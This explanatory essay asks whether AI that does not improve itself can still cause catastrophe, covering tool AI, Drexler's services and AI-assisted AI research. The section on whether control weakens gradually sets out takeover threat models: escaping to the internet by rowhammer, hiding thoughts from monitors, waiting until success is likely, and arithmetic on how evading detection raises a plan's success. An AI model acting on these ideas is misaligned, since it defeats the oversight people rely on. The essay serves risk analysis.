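# Narrow AI, self-improvement and danger: can a capable system that does not improve itself still cause catastrophe?

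## What narrow, general and self-improving mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that is competent only in a limited field, such as chess, protein structure or weather forecasting. Some people argue that AI will stay safe if developers build only narrow systems that cannot improve themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others disagree with them about whether a capable system that does not improve itself could still cause a catastrophe.

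The question is hard partly because its terms are ambiguous. People use "narrow" to describe a system's training, its abilities or just its job, and they use "self-improving" both for a system that practises chess against itself and for one that designs its own successor. People who use either word also often make an unstated assumption about whether the system acts on its own.

### Narrow and general AI

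General AI is competent across many unrelated fields and can take up new ones. Narrow and general are the ends of a scale, and a system's scope (the range of fields and tasks in which it is competent or in use) can fall anywhere along it. *Narrow AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, places large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, well toward the general end because text is such a wide domain. As of 2023, the entry still rated them less general than a human.

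A narrow system can be highly capable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems separately on breadth, the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level, and depth, how it compares with skilled humans at a given task. The chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, both get the top grade for depth, "Superhuman Narrow AI". The paper classes ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as general but gives it the lowest grade, roughly the level of an unskilled person on most tasks.

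Some purposes need a finer division than narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate generality on a scale from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks; at level 2 it handles a family of similar tasks; at level 3 it works across domains that require different cognitive abilities; at level 5 it can do everything a human mind can do. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at 3. These placements are judgement calls. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a test of generality should include and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, is still at the stage of proposing a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to measure against.

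A system can be narrow in at least four ways:

- by training data, when everything it learned from comes from one field;
- by output, when it can produce only one kind of thing, such as a chess move;
- by ability, when it is good at only one kind of task;
- by use, when people put it to only one purpose.

A chess engine is narrow on all four counts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, which scored positions by handcrafted features such as material, mobility and king safety, then searched for the best move. None of this is useful outside chess.

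AlphaFold, by contrast, is narrow in the first three senses but much wider in the fourth. Its data, output and ability all concern protein structure, but people can use a protein structure to design a drug, engineer an enzyme or learn how a cell works.

An airline might put a large language model behind its help page and instruct it to discuss only bookings. The model's use is then narrow, but it learned from text on almost every subject, it can output any text, including computer code, and its abilities are as broad as they were before the airline bought access. If the airline removes the instruction, the model can be used for other subjects again. If the airline lets the model return only "refund" or "no refund", its output is narrow too, though its abilities are still general.

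The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, counts a model as general-purpose if it is competent at many different kinds of task, however its provider markets it. The airline's chatbot would therefore still run on a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidelines set a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, but even a model above it is not general-purpose if it specialises in, say, weather forecasting or gaming and lacks general capabilities.

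For the safety argument, narrow ability probably matters more than narrow use. A limit on use lasts only as long as someone enforces it, whereas a system that lacks an ability lacks it no matter who is using it.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

Self-improvement means that a system makes itself or its successor more capable by changing its code, its training or its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). People use the term for at least three different things.

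The mildest is learning during training, and the standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues describe. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability **p** for each possible move and a number *v*, its estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure then plays out many continuations from that position, using **p** and *v* to decide which are worth exploring, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game finishes with a result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to make this quantity smaller:

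*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term pulls the estimate *v* towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's initial move predictions towards what the search found after more computation, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network immediately guides a stronger search in the next games, which supplies better targets for the next update.

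AlphaZero started from random play, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, it played better than the chess engine Stockfish. The fully trained version lost none of the games in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

Silver and colleagues chose the search procedure, the network's architecture and the formula above, and the training loop changed none of these, only the network's weights. The method is fairly general, since it also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost no adjustment. But each network it produces is narrow. The researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a chess network cannot play Go well. A training program that people wrote, not the network itself, alters the weights, so whether this counts as self-improvement depends on where one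 draws the system's boundary.

In the second kind, the one most people have in mind when they worry, the system changes its own code or weights, and the changes can extend to the procedures by which it learns. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes this from adaptation, in which a system uses earlier inputs to change its later outputs. One of the levels of autonomy in its taxonomy is a system that adapts but does not modify itself. Some cases are borderline. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention 2022 work by Zelikman and colleagues in which a language model gets better at reasoning through further training on its own successful attempts. The model supplies the training material, but people still design the procedure.

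In the third kind, a system helps people build its successor. An engineer who uses an AI coding assistant to write training software for the next version is an example, even if the current assistant's weights never change. The boundary with the second kind is blurry, because the human's involvement matters less as engineers accept more of the assistant's work without checking it.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

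Self-improvement is recursive when each gain makes the next one easier to achieve. The classic argument about where this leads comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in ability, would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's short passage at the start of *The Singularity* and treats it as the basic argument of the subject.

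Good's machine is general by definition, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. The better machine it designs may be a new one, so the argument doesn't require a system that modifies itself.

The argument also needs a premise about how much each round of improvement adds. If each generation of machines is 10% more able than the last, ability compounds without limit. But if the first redesign adds 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, because the remaining improvements get harder to find, ability levels off about 21% above where it started. Whether the rise is explosive also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky later framed the issue as how fast a mind's ability grows when it uses its gains to improve its thinking further, and in the same report he called it an open problem.

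In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "go foom", as it came to be known. The posts make up most of their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson accepted that such loops contribute to growth, but he thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the world's rate of economic growth.

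Hanson's real-life test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build rapidly improving sets of tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

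In his reply, Yudkowsky emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He used recursivity and the way early gains can build on one another to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term "recursivity", and he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

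Engelbart's story counts against the idea that any loop of tools improving tools must take off. It is weaker evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because his loop depended on human brains, which the tools did not change. The dispute was also about how fast AI would take off, and both sides assumed that the AI would be general. Even if Hanson is entirely right, that doesn't settle whether a powerful system that does not improve itself could be dangerous.

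### Agents, tools and frozen models

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of "agent". The one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. Stricter definitions require a system's actions to contribute consistently to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour beforehand. The EU's AI Act does not define "AI agent", as the European Commission's service desk for the Act acknowledges. The useful definition for the present dispute is close to the stricter ones. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

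Tool AI, by contrast, gives people information or plans and leaves them to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term in a critique of Yudkowsky's institute and meant it as a proposal for safer AI. LessWrong's *Tool AI* repeats his example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "tool AI" more broadly and includes agents, but only if they are narrow and controllable.

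Whether a system is a tool or an agent often depends on things outside the model. A financial model that recommends trades is a tool, but with the same weights it becomes an agent when it is connected to an account and given permission to trade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates five levels of autonomy using one example system and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. Only the user's role changes from level to level. Morris and colleagues similarly write that growing capability "unlocks" higher autonomy without determining it.

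A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. It can still use information from earlier in a conversation, and if its developers let it keep notes, it can carry lessons from one task to the next. It can also write code for its successor, which is self-improvement of the third kind. Having frozen weights is therefore a weaker condition than not self-improving at all, the property that Yudkowsky's label KANSI ("known-algorithm non-self-improving") describes.

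Scope, self-improvement and agency can vary independently, at least in principle. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer, have the same autonomy (3 out of 5) and very different generality (1 and 3), while the Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude and less general. None of their four scales tracks self-improvement. In practice there is some correlation, and Morris and colleagues expect the higher levels of autonomy to work well only in systems that can, for instance, tell when to ask a human for help. Still, real and imagined systems fill quite different combinations:

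| System | Scope | Self-improvement | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow: protein structure | None in use | Tool |
| AlphaZero during training | Narrow: one game per network | Learns from its own games by a fixed method | Acts, but only on the board |
| Waymo self-driving car | Narrow: driving | None in use; engineers update it | Agent on public roads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer access | Fairly general | None in use; weights frozen | Agent, under partial supervision |
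| Imagined question-answering system that rewrites its own training code | General | Full | Tool: answers questions and takes no other outside action |

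## The argument that AI stays safe if self-improvement is left out

### The argument in four steps

A short version of the argument appears in a LessWrong comment on *The Alignment Problem*, a July 2022 post in which the user lsusr summarised Yudkowsky's views. The commenter asked how the world would get from narrow AI to AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Anticipating the answer "foom", the commenter replied that people had already built narrow systems that did not foom, and could build more by leaving out anything that would let a system recursively improve itself. A footnote added that nobody could tell a system how to improve itself anyway, since people don't really understand how to do it.

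Another commenter objected that when developers are already working at the edge of what they can control, a slight increase in the AI's power is enough for them to lose control. The first commenter replied that a slight increase in power usually means a slight decrease in control, and asked what, other than foom, would make the decrease so much larger.

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

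1. Narrow AI systems exist, and none of them has exploded in ability.
2. Without self-improvement, a system's power grows gradually and people lose control of it gradually, so they can stop in time.
3. Developers can leave self-improvement out, and they do not know how to put it in.
4. Developers can therefore build capable narrow systems safely.

Step 4 addresses what developers can do and leaves open what they will do. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's stated worry was that people would have no motive to keep AI narrow. The thread's comparison of AI with cars, which nobody would buy without brakes, is about that motive. The argument also treats safety as a matter of control, but a system that stays under control can still do great harm if the people controlling it want it to.

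Premise 1 is true, but it gives the argument little support. A chess engine cannot write software, so neither side would expect one to set off an intelligence explosion, and the fact that none has is hardly evidence for either view. The disagreement is over much stronger systems. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, the leading AI companies say they want to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do.

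A good safety record among weak systems may even be misleading. In a 2011 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, which they edited and released as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A self-driving car that sees better will crash less often, but a long run of such improvements is weak evidence about the safety of a system clever enough to mislead its testers.

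Premise 3 depends on how developers build AI, and it needs to be discussed separately. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and two longer proposals for safe AI help show where that premise is weak.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions could not just report those results. He sketched a two-line program that runs a prediction function on some data and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction.

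Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in his 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. A LessWrong user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps, his example of such a tool, scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the one that scores best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no overall goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

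Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool explains *A* to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose to build the tool. IBM's Watson, for instance, answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top answers with a score for each instead.

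This proposal is quite different from the LessWrong comment, because Karnofsky insisted on leaving out only independent action. His tool can be fully general and can even undergo self-improvement. He suggested that developers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields a better tool. He also expected the relevant self-improvement abilities to arrive with or after strong general AI, so developers would already have a powerful tool by the time they could start such a process.

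Tallinn saw three possibilities for a system of this kind. If it cannot predict the effects of changing its own code, it isn't really more powerful than its makers. If it can predict them and makes the changes, the classic recursive takeoff follows. If it can predict them but makes no changes, the arrangement is unstable, because someone only has to connect the system to a trivial "master program" with a goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the system for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

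Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of tool AI, agreed that his two-line program would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about someone attaching it to a runaway goal. He therefore did not think that leaving out independent action would make a powerful system safe regardless of who used it.

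The proposal also relies on users being able to judge the plans they get. One commenter under the 2012 repost joked about a user who gives the program the goal "peace on earth" and approves its leading plan, and two years later nothing is left but crickets. A driver can see from a map roughly what following a route will involve, but someone who asks for a plan to end all wars may be unable to check the answer, however clearly the program presents it. Karnofsky's tool would display intermediate outcomes and let the user add constraints, which helps if the display includes the outcomes that matter.

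Some of Karnofsky's assumptions now look wrong. Tallinn thought a self-improving system was the more likely route to superintelligence, because developers could use early versions to build later ones. Karnofsky disagreed. He accepted that trial and error could work in chess, where people know the rules completely, but thought that learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the world. He pointed out that people had mostly written the algorithms of superhuman programs themselves, and he expected general AI to be developed similarly. AlphaZero has since learned chess from the rules alone, and language models have gained broad abilities from text, without a simulation of the world and before anyone had worked out what general intelligence consists of. His distinction between calculating and acting has held up better. A language model only returns text until someone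 connects it to something that acts on the text, though people now do this routinely.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of AI services could do the work people expect of a single general AI. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. Together they could eventually cover almost any task, including the development of new services. Some services might be agents, but agents would be one product among many and would not drive progress.

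In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It could handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns, but it would still be a translation app, without the goal of taking over the world or even of getting better at translation. He compared this with physical technology, in which people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body.

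Alexander also took Drexler to mean that the services would not improve themselves, and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice. In his own summary, however, Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, possibly to the point of recursive improvement, and he considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He denies only that a single self-modifying agent has to drive it. For example, one service might propose new network designs, another write the training software and a third test the results. Those results would lead to better versions of all three services, although none had changed its own code.

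This is a serious problem for anyone who cites Drexler in support of premise 2. His model suggests that developers could leave self-improvement out of every individual system and still get an explosive rise in ability from the systems as a group. He argues that people can keep this process safe by guiding and monitoring it from outside the central research loop, and that doing so need not slow it down. But his argument relies on good oversight of fast progress, while the LessWrong commenter was counting on progress being slow.

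Drexler argues that developers can limit a service's task without limiting its knowledge, and that a translation service may do better work if it knows a lot about the world. Such a service would be narrow in its use and output, but perhaps not in its underlying abilities, which matter most for safety.

Drexler accepts that the services would bring many risks. They could help someone develop a dangerous general agent or give malicious people new powers, and he thinks researchers need to study further how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. Alexander had doubts about tasks such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, which offers few past examples to learn from and seems to need the common sense that people get from knowing many fields. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that a system with such broad understanding could still be a service rather than an agent. Alexander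 also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether good thinking always involves some agency, such as choosing which books to read or whose advice to seek, but he came to no firm conclusion.

### Does control weaken gradually?

Premise 2 combines three claims: that ability grows gradually unless a system improves itself, that control weakens at the same pace as ability grows, and that people will notice and stop in time.

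Karnofsky himself gave a counterexample to the claim about gradual growth. He reminded Tallinn that once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it practically overnight, without rewriting any of their own code. He thought the same could happen with prediction. He was arguing that a fast rise in ability need not be unsafe, but his example also shows that ability can rise quickly without self-improvement.

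The second commenter in the thread under *The Alignment Problem* replied that control can still fail at a threshold even if ability grows slowly. The commenter argued that attackers have an advantage over defenders at high levels of ability, because a system needs to cross only one threshold. Two of the commenter's examples don't require an intelligence explosion. In one, a system becomes able to complete a plan to reach the internet by "rowhammer", a technique that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. In the other, a system learns to hide its thoughts before anyone spots them.

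Suppose that a hypothetical harmful plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that the system succeeds at each with probability *p*. The whole plan then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 2.8% when *p* is 0.7 and 59.9% when *p* is 0.95. Making the system about a third more reliable at each step therefore makes it about 21 times as likely to complete the plan.

The same small gain in *p* also matters more as the system gets better. Raising *p* from 0.70 to 0.71 adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 6.6 points.

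The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the system cannot recover from a failed step, and that no human responds. None of these assumptions is very realistic. If the steps depend on similar skills, for example, a system that manages one is more likely to manage the rest. The table shows what happens if the system gets a second try at each step, or if people have a 20% chance of detecting and stopping the plan at each step:

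| Success rate per step | Basic case | One retry per step | 20% chance per step that people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 97.5% | 6.4% |

Retries make the plan dangerous at a much lower level of skill. Oversight has the opposite effect, and even fairly weak monitoring helps a lot if it has ten chances to detect the plan. This partly supports the commenter who proposed the argument, but the monitoring has to stay effective as the system improves. If the system gets better at hiding what it is doing and the chance of detection falls from 20% to 2% per step, the plan's chance of success at *p* = 0.95 rises from 6.4% to 48.9%.

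So steady improvement can produce a steep loss of control without self-improvement. The calculation does not show that any system would attempt such a plan, or that real plans divide neatly into ten steps. The change is also gradual, and a developer who measured the right things could see the danger coming. At *p* = 0.7, a five-step version of the plan would succeed 16.8% of the time, so tests on shorter plans would give some warning.

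At *p* = 0.7, about 97 out of 100 attempts at the full plan would fail, and people would probably notice some of those failures and be warned. However, another comment in the thread raised the possibility of an AI that behaves well only because it has a low tolerance for risk, until one day it stops behaving well. Such a system might make no attempt until it was likely to succeed. Developers who waited for a minor incident before taking precautions might then never see one, which makes deliberate testing much more important.

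*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, another LessWrong post, argues that AI is safer because developers normally freeze a network's weights once they deploy it. According to the post, a frozen network cannot form new memories, know which steps of a plan it has completed or form a strategy to stop people turning it off. This confuses memory with learning. A frozen model that can consult the conversation so far, or its own notes, can move from one step to the next without any change to its weights. Withholding those records would be a real restriction, but it is separate from freezing the weights.

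The best case for premise 2 is probably that slow progress would give people time to prepare. A comment on *The Problem* argues that if AIs that roughly match humans at broad skills such as software engineering and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the stronger systems will arrive in a world that the weaker ones have already made very different. People could use the weaker AIs to find security holes or to watch other AIs. Gradual progress could therefore improve the defences as well as the attacker, which the ten-step calculation leaves out. How much this helps depends on how long the gap lasts and what people do with it. Leaving out self-improvement would probably make the gap longer, but Karnofsky's arithmetic example is a reason not to count on several years.

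## Whether the capacity for self-improvement can be left out

The LessWrong commenter's third premise is that developers can leave self-improvement out of an AI system, and wouldn't know how to put it in anyway. The first claim is clearly true of a chess engine or a weather model. It is less clearly true of a system that can program, because that system might also be able to write the code that trains an AI.

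### Powerful AI that does not modify itself

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI), an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what a powerful system without self-improvement might look like. The system uses algorithms its builders understand and does not modify itself to any great extent. Its advantage might come simply from running on a very large computing cluster. In the entry's example, the AI can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while its cautious builders constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

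Leaving out self-improvement would make several safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, or whether a system that can rewrite itself will keep its original goals and safeguards. Another is ontology identification, or finding the things people care about inside the system's own model of the world, which is harder if the system keeps replacing that model. Developers who had left out a dangerous ability would also have less reason to worry that the system would add it back.

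Developers who leave out self-improvement give up whatever ability the system could have gained from it. Nobody knows how large that loss would be, or at what stage of development it would start to matter. If the loss is large, a more reckless project could reach a decisive level of ability first. Arbital gives this as one reason MIRI did not restrict its research to KANSI designs.

Developers may also intend to build a KANSI system and fail. People cannot rewire their own brains, but they made calculators from the materials around them because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how their brains do it. An AI that cannot change its own weights might similarly build tools outside itself if it thinks very differently from how it would choose to. Its developers might then have to supervise it constantly, and could still miss some cases of this.

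Yudkowsky had used a more demanding example in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which is mostly about other problems with Karnofsky's proposal. No person can look at a scrambled Rubik's Cube and produce a solution of at most 20 moves. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the problem's structure and writing a program that worked quite differently from their own intuition. "We do all that without being self-modifying," he wrote, "but it's still a capability to respect."

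He was answering the idea that developers could copy the brain's method of prediction, run it on faster hardware and get superhuman plans. He argued that such a system would have to do original computer science and write its own code to beat humanity's best solutions. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human planner that did not improve itself. Even if they could, he thought leaving out self-modification would remove "only one dimension of the work" of making it safe.

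Both examples apply directly to a frozen language model that can run code. Suppose the model is bad at searching through chemical reactions. It can write a search program, save it and use it again next week. The weights have not changed, but the model and its growing library of programs can do things that the model alone could not. Developers could stop this by forbidding the model to run code or save files, but for many purposes they would lose most of what made it useful.

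### Does it matter who does the improving?

A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that there is no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing and building AI. The commenter argues that people already do AI research with powerful computational tools, that these tools will get better, and that at some point human involvement will no longer help. Whether people understand and control the resulting systems would then depend on what the tools are like, not on whether a tool is working on itself.

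The commenter considers two ways AI-designed AI might still cause trouble. First, systems might become very good at designing capable AI without becoming nearly as good at helping people control it. That would be a serious problem, but it comes from the tools' uneven abilities, which a tool that never modified itself could also have. Second, an AI might design new systems of its own accord. In that case, the commenter says, people have already lost control of the first AI. If people can control one year's systems, using them to help design the next year's systems should not make the new ones significantly harder to control.

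A reply defends the entry. Its writer thinks that AI systems which create other AI algorithms will probably give no help at all with alignment. The example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat. The writer also draws the line differently, by whether people still understand the algorithm. They do after ordinary neural-network training, even though one can describe that training as a network "improving itself". KANSI is useful if a well-resourced organisation can reach advanced AI with known algorithms and a lot of computing power, keep the system's internal representations reasonably transparent, and still not fall behind smaller rivals that let AI redesign AI.

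The first commenter was not persuaded. The commenter accepted that AI might well help more with capability than with alignment, because developers can test directly whether a new design is more capable but may need human judgement to tell whether it is better aligned. However, the commenter argued that this does not mean AI would help "not at all" with alignment. The commenter also granted that keeping the same designs for longer can make control somewhat easier.

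The defence of KANSI is weaker for present-day language models than for the systems its defender had in mind. Developers know the algorithm that trains a language model, but they generally cannot read from the weights what the model has learned. They have the "known algorithm" only in part, which makes the system's thoughts harder to monitor, whether or not it modifies itself.

The objection weakens premise 3 more. If the danger lies in AI speeding up the design of AI, a developer who wants to avoid it would have to not only deny a model access to its own weights but also not use the model for AI research.

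### A loop that runs through a company

Google DeepMind reported an early example in 2025. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into further rounds. DeepMind used it to make part of the code that trains its Gemini language models run 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. That saving is small, and AlphaEvolve is fairly specialised, since it works only on problems where a computer can score the answer. But Gemini models had proposed the changes, so a Gemini model had in effect sped up the training of its successors without altering its own weights.

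By 2026 the most detailed figures came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and it warned that the second almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

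Anthropic also gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speedup. The result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

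Deciding what to investigate is a different skill from engineering work such as writing fast code. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

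The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

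In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", as Campbell (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* that "leads" means the AI does most of the work on an activity while a researcher supervises. The share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. None of the activities was fully autonomous. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research and development activities, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale. Claude was therefore rating its own work. Generous ratings would inflate the share, but they would less easily explain its steep rise if they were equally generous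 throughout.

Anthropic made an even stronger claim to investors in a video it released in November for its stock-market flotation. According to a transcript by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, the company said that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Mythos got it running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Because the video is a sales presentation, it is weak evidence for the exact number of days, but better evidence that the company sees AI-assisted development as part of its competitive advantage.

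Like Anthropic, OpenAI works this way. Willison describes a chart OpenAI published in September, which shows its median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August.

All this is self-improvement of the third kind, in which a system helps people build its successor. It also undermines the claim that developers would not know how to build self-improvement in. Anthropic got this far without a theory of self-improvement, by training models to program and run experiments and then giving them its own programs and experiments to work on.

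Anthropic tried something like leaving out just the skill of building AI in the version of Claude it sold. The June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison, describes hidden safeguards that made the model less effective at developing frontier language models, for example at building training pipelines or designing AI chips. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, partly because users would not know when the safeguards were limiting the model, and Anthropic walked the policy back. Removing material on AI research from the training data would be more thorough, if the model did not learn the skill from related fields anyway.

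Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, criticised Anthropic for restricting everyone except itself. He argued that if the aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard did not want a slowdown, but his criticism shows the main weakness of the safeguards as a test of premise 3, which is that they limited what customers could do with Fable 5 while Anthropic kept using its own models.

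### How much faster the loop makes research

A company can automate most of its research and still speed up much less than one might expect. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old pace. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the part AI speeds up and 20 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so it can never run more than 5 times faster.

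In general, if AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*). Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the result for different human shares:

| Share of work still at human pace | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
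| None | 10× | 100× | No limit from human work |

If humans still do half the work, making the AI another ten times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speed. Reducing the human share from 20% to 5% helps much more. Anthropic ran into this bottleneck when its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. It now has Claude review every proposed change too, which removes some of the human work that slows progress.

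The calculation assumes that a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tested that assumption against Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code were useful only with a matching amount of other work, it would make sense for them to produce at most twice as much code, however fast coding became. They produced eight times as much. Kwa concluded that researchers can partly substitute one kind of work for the other, for instance by running many more experiments when they are short of good ideas.

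He therefore preferred a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which code output increases and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive. In the 80/20 example, the formula gives 10^0.8, or about 6.3 times, and has no ceiling. The 5-times limit therefore depends on the assumption of fixed proportions.

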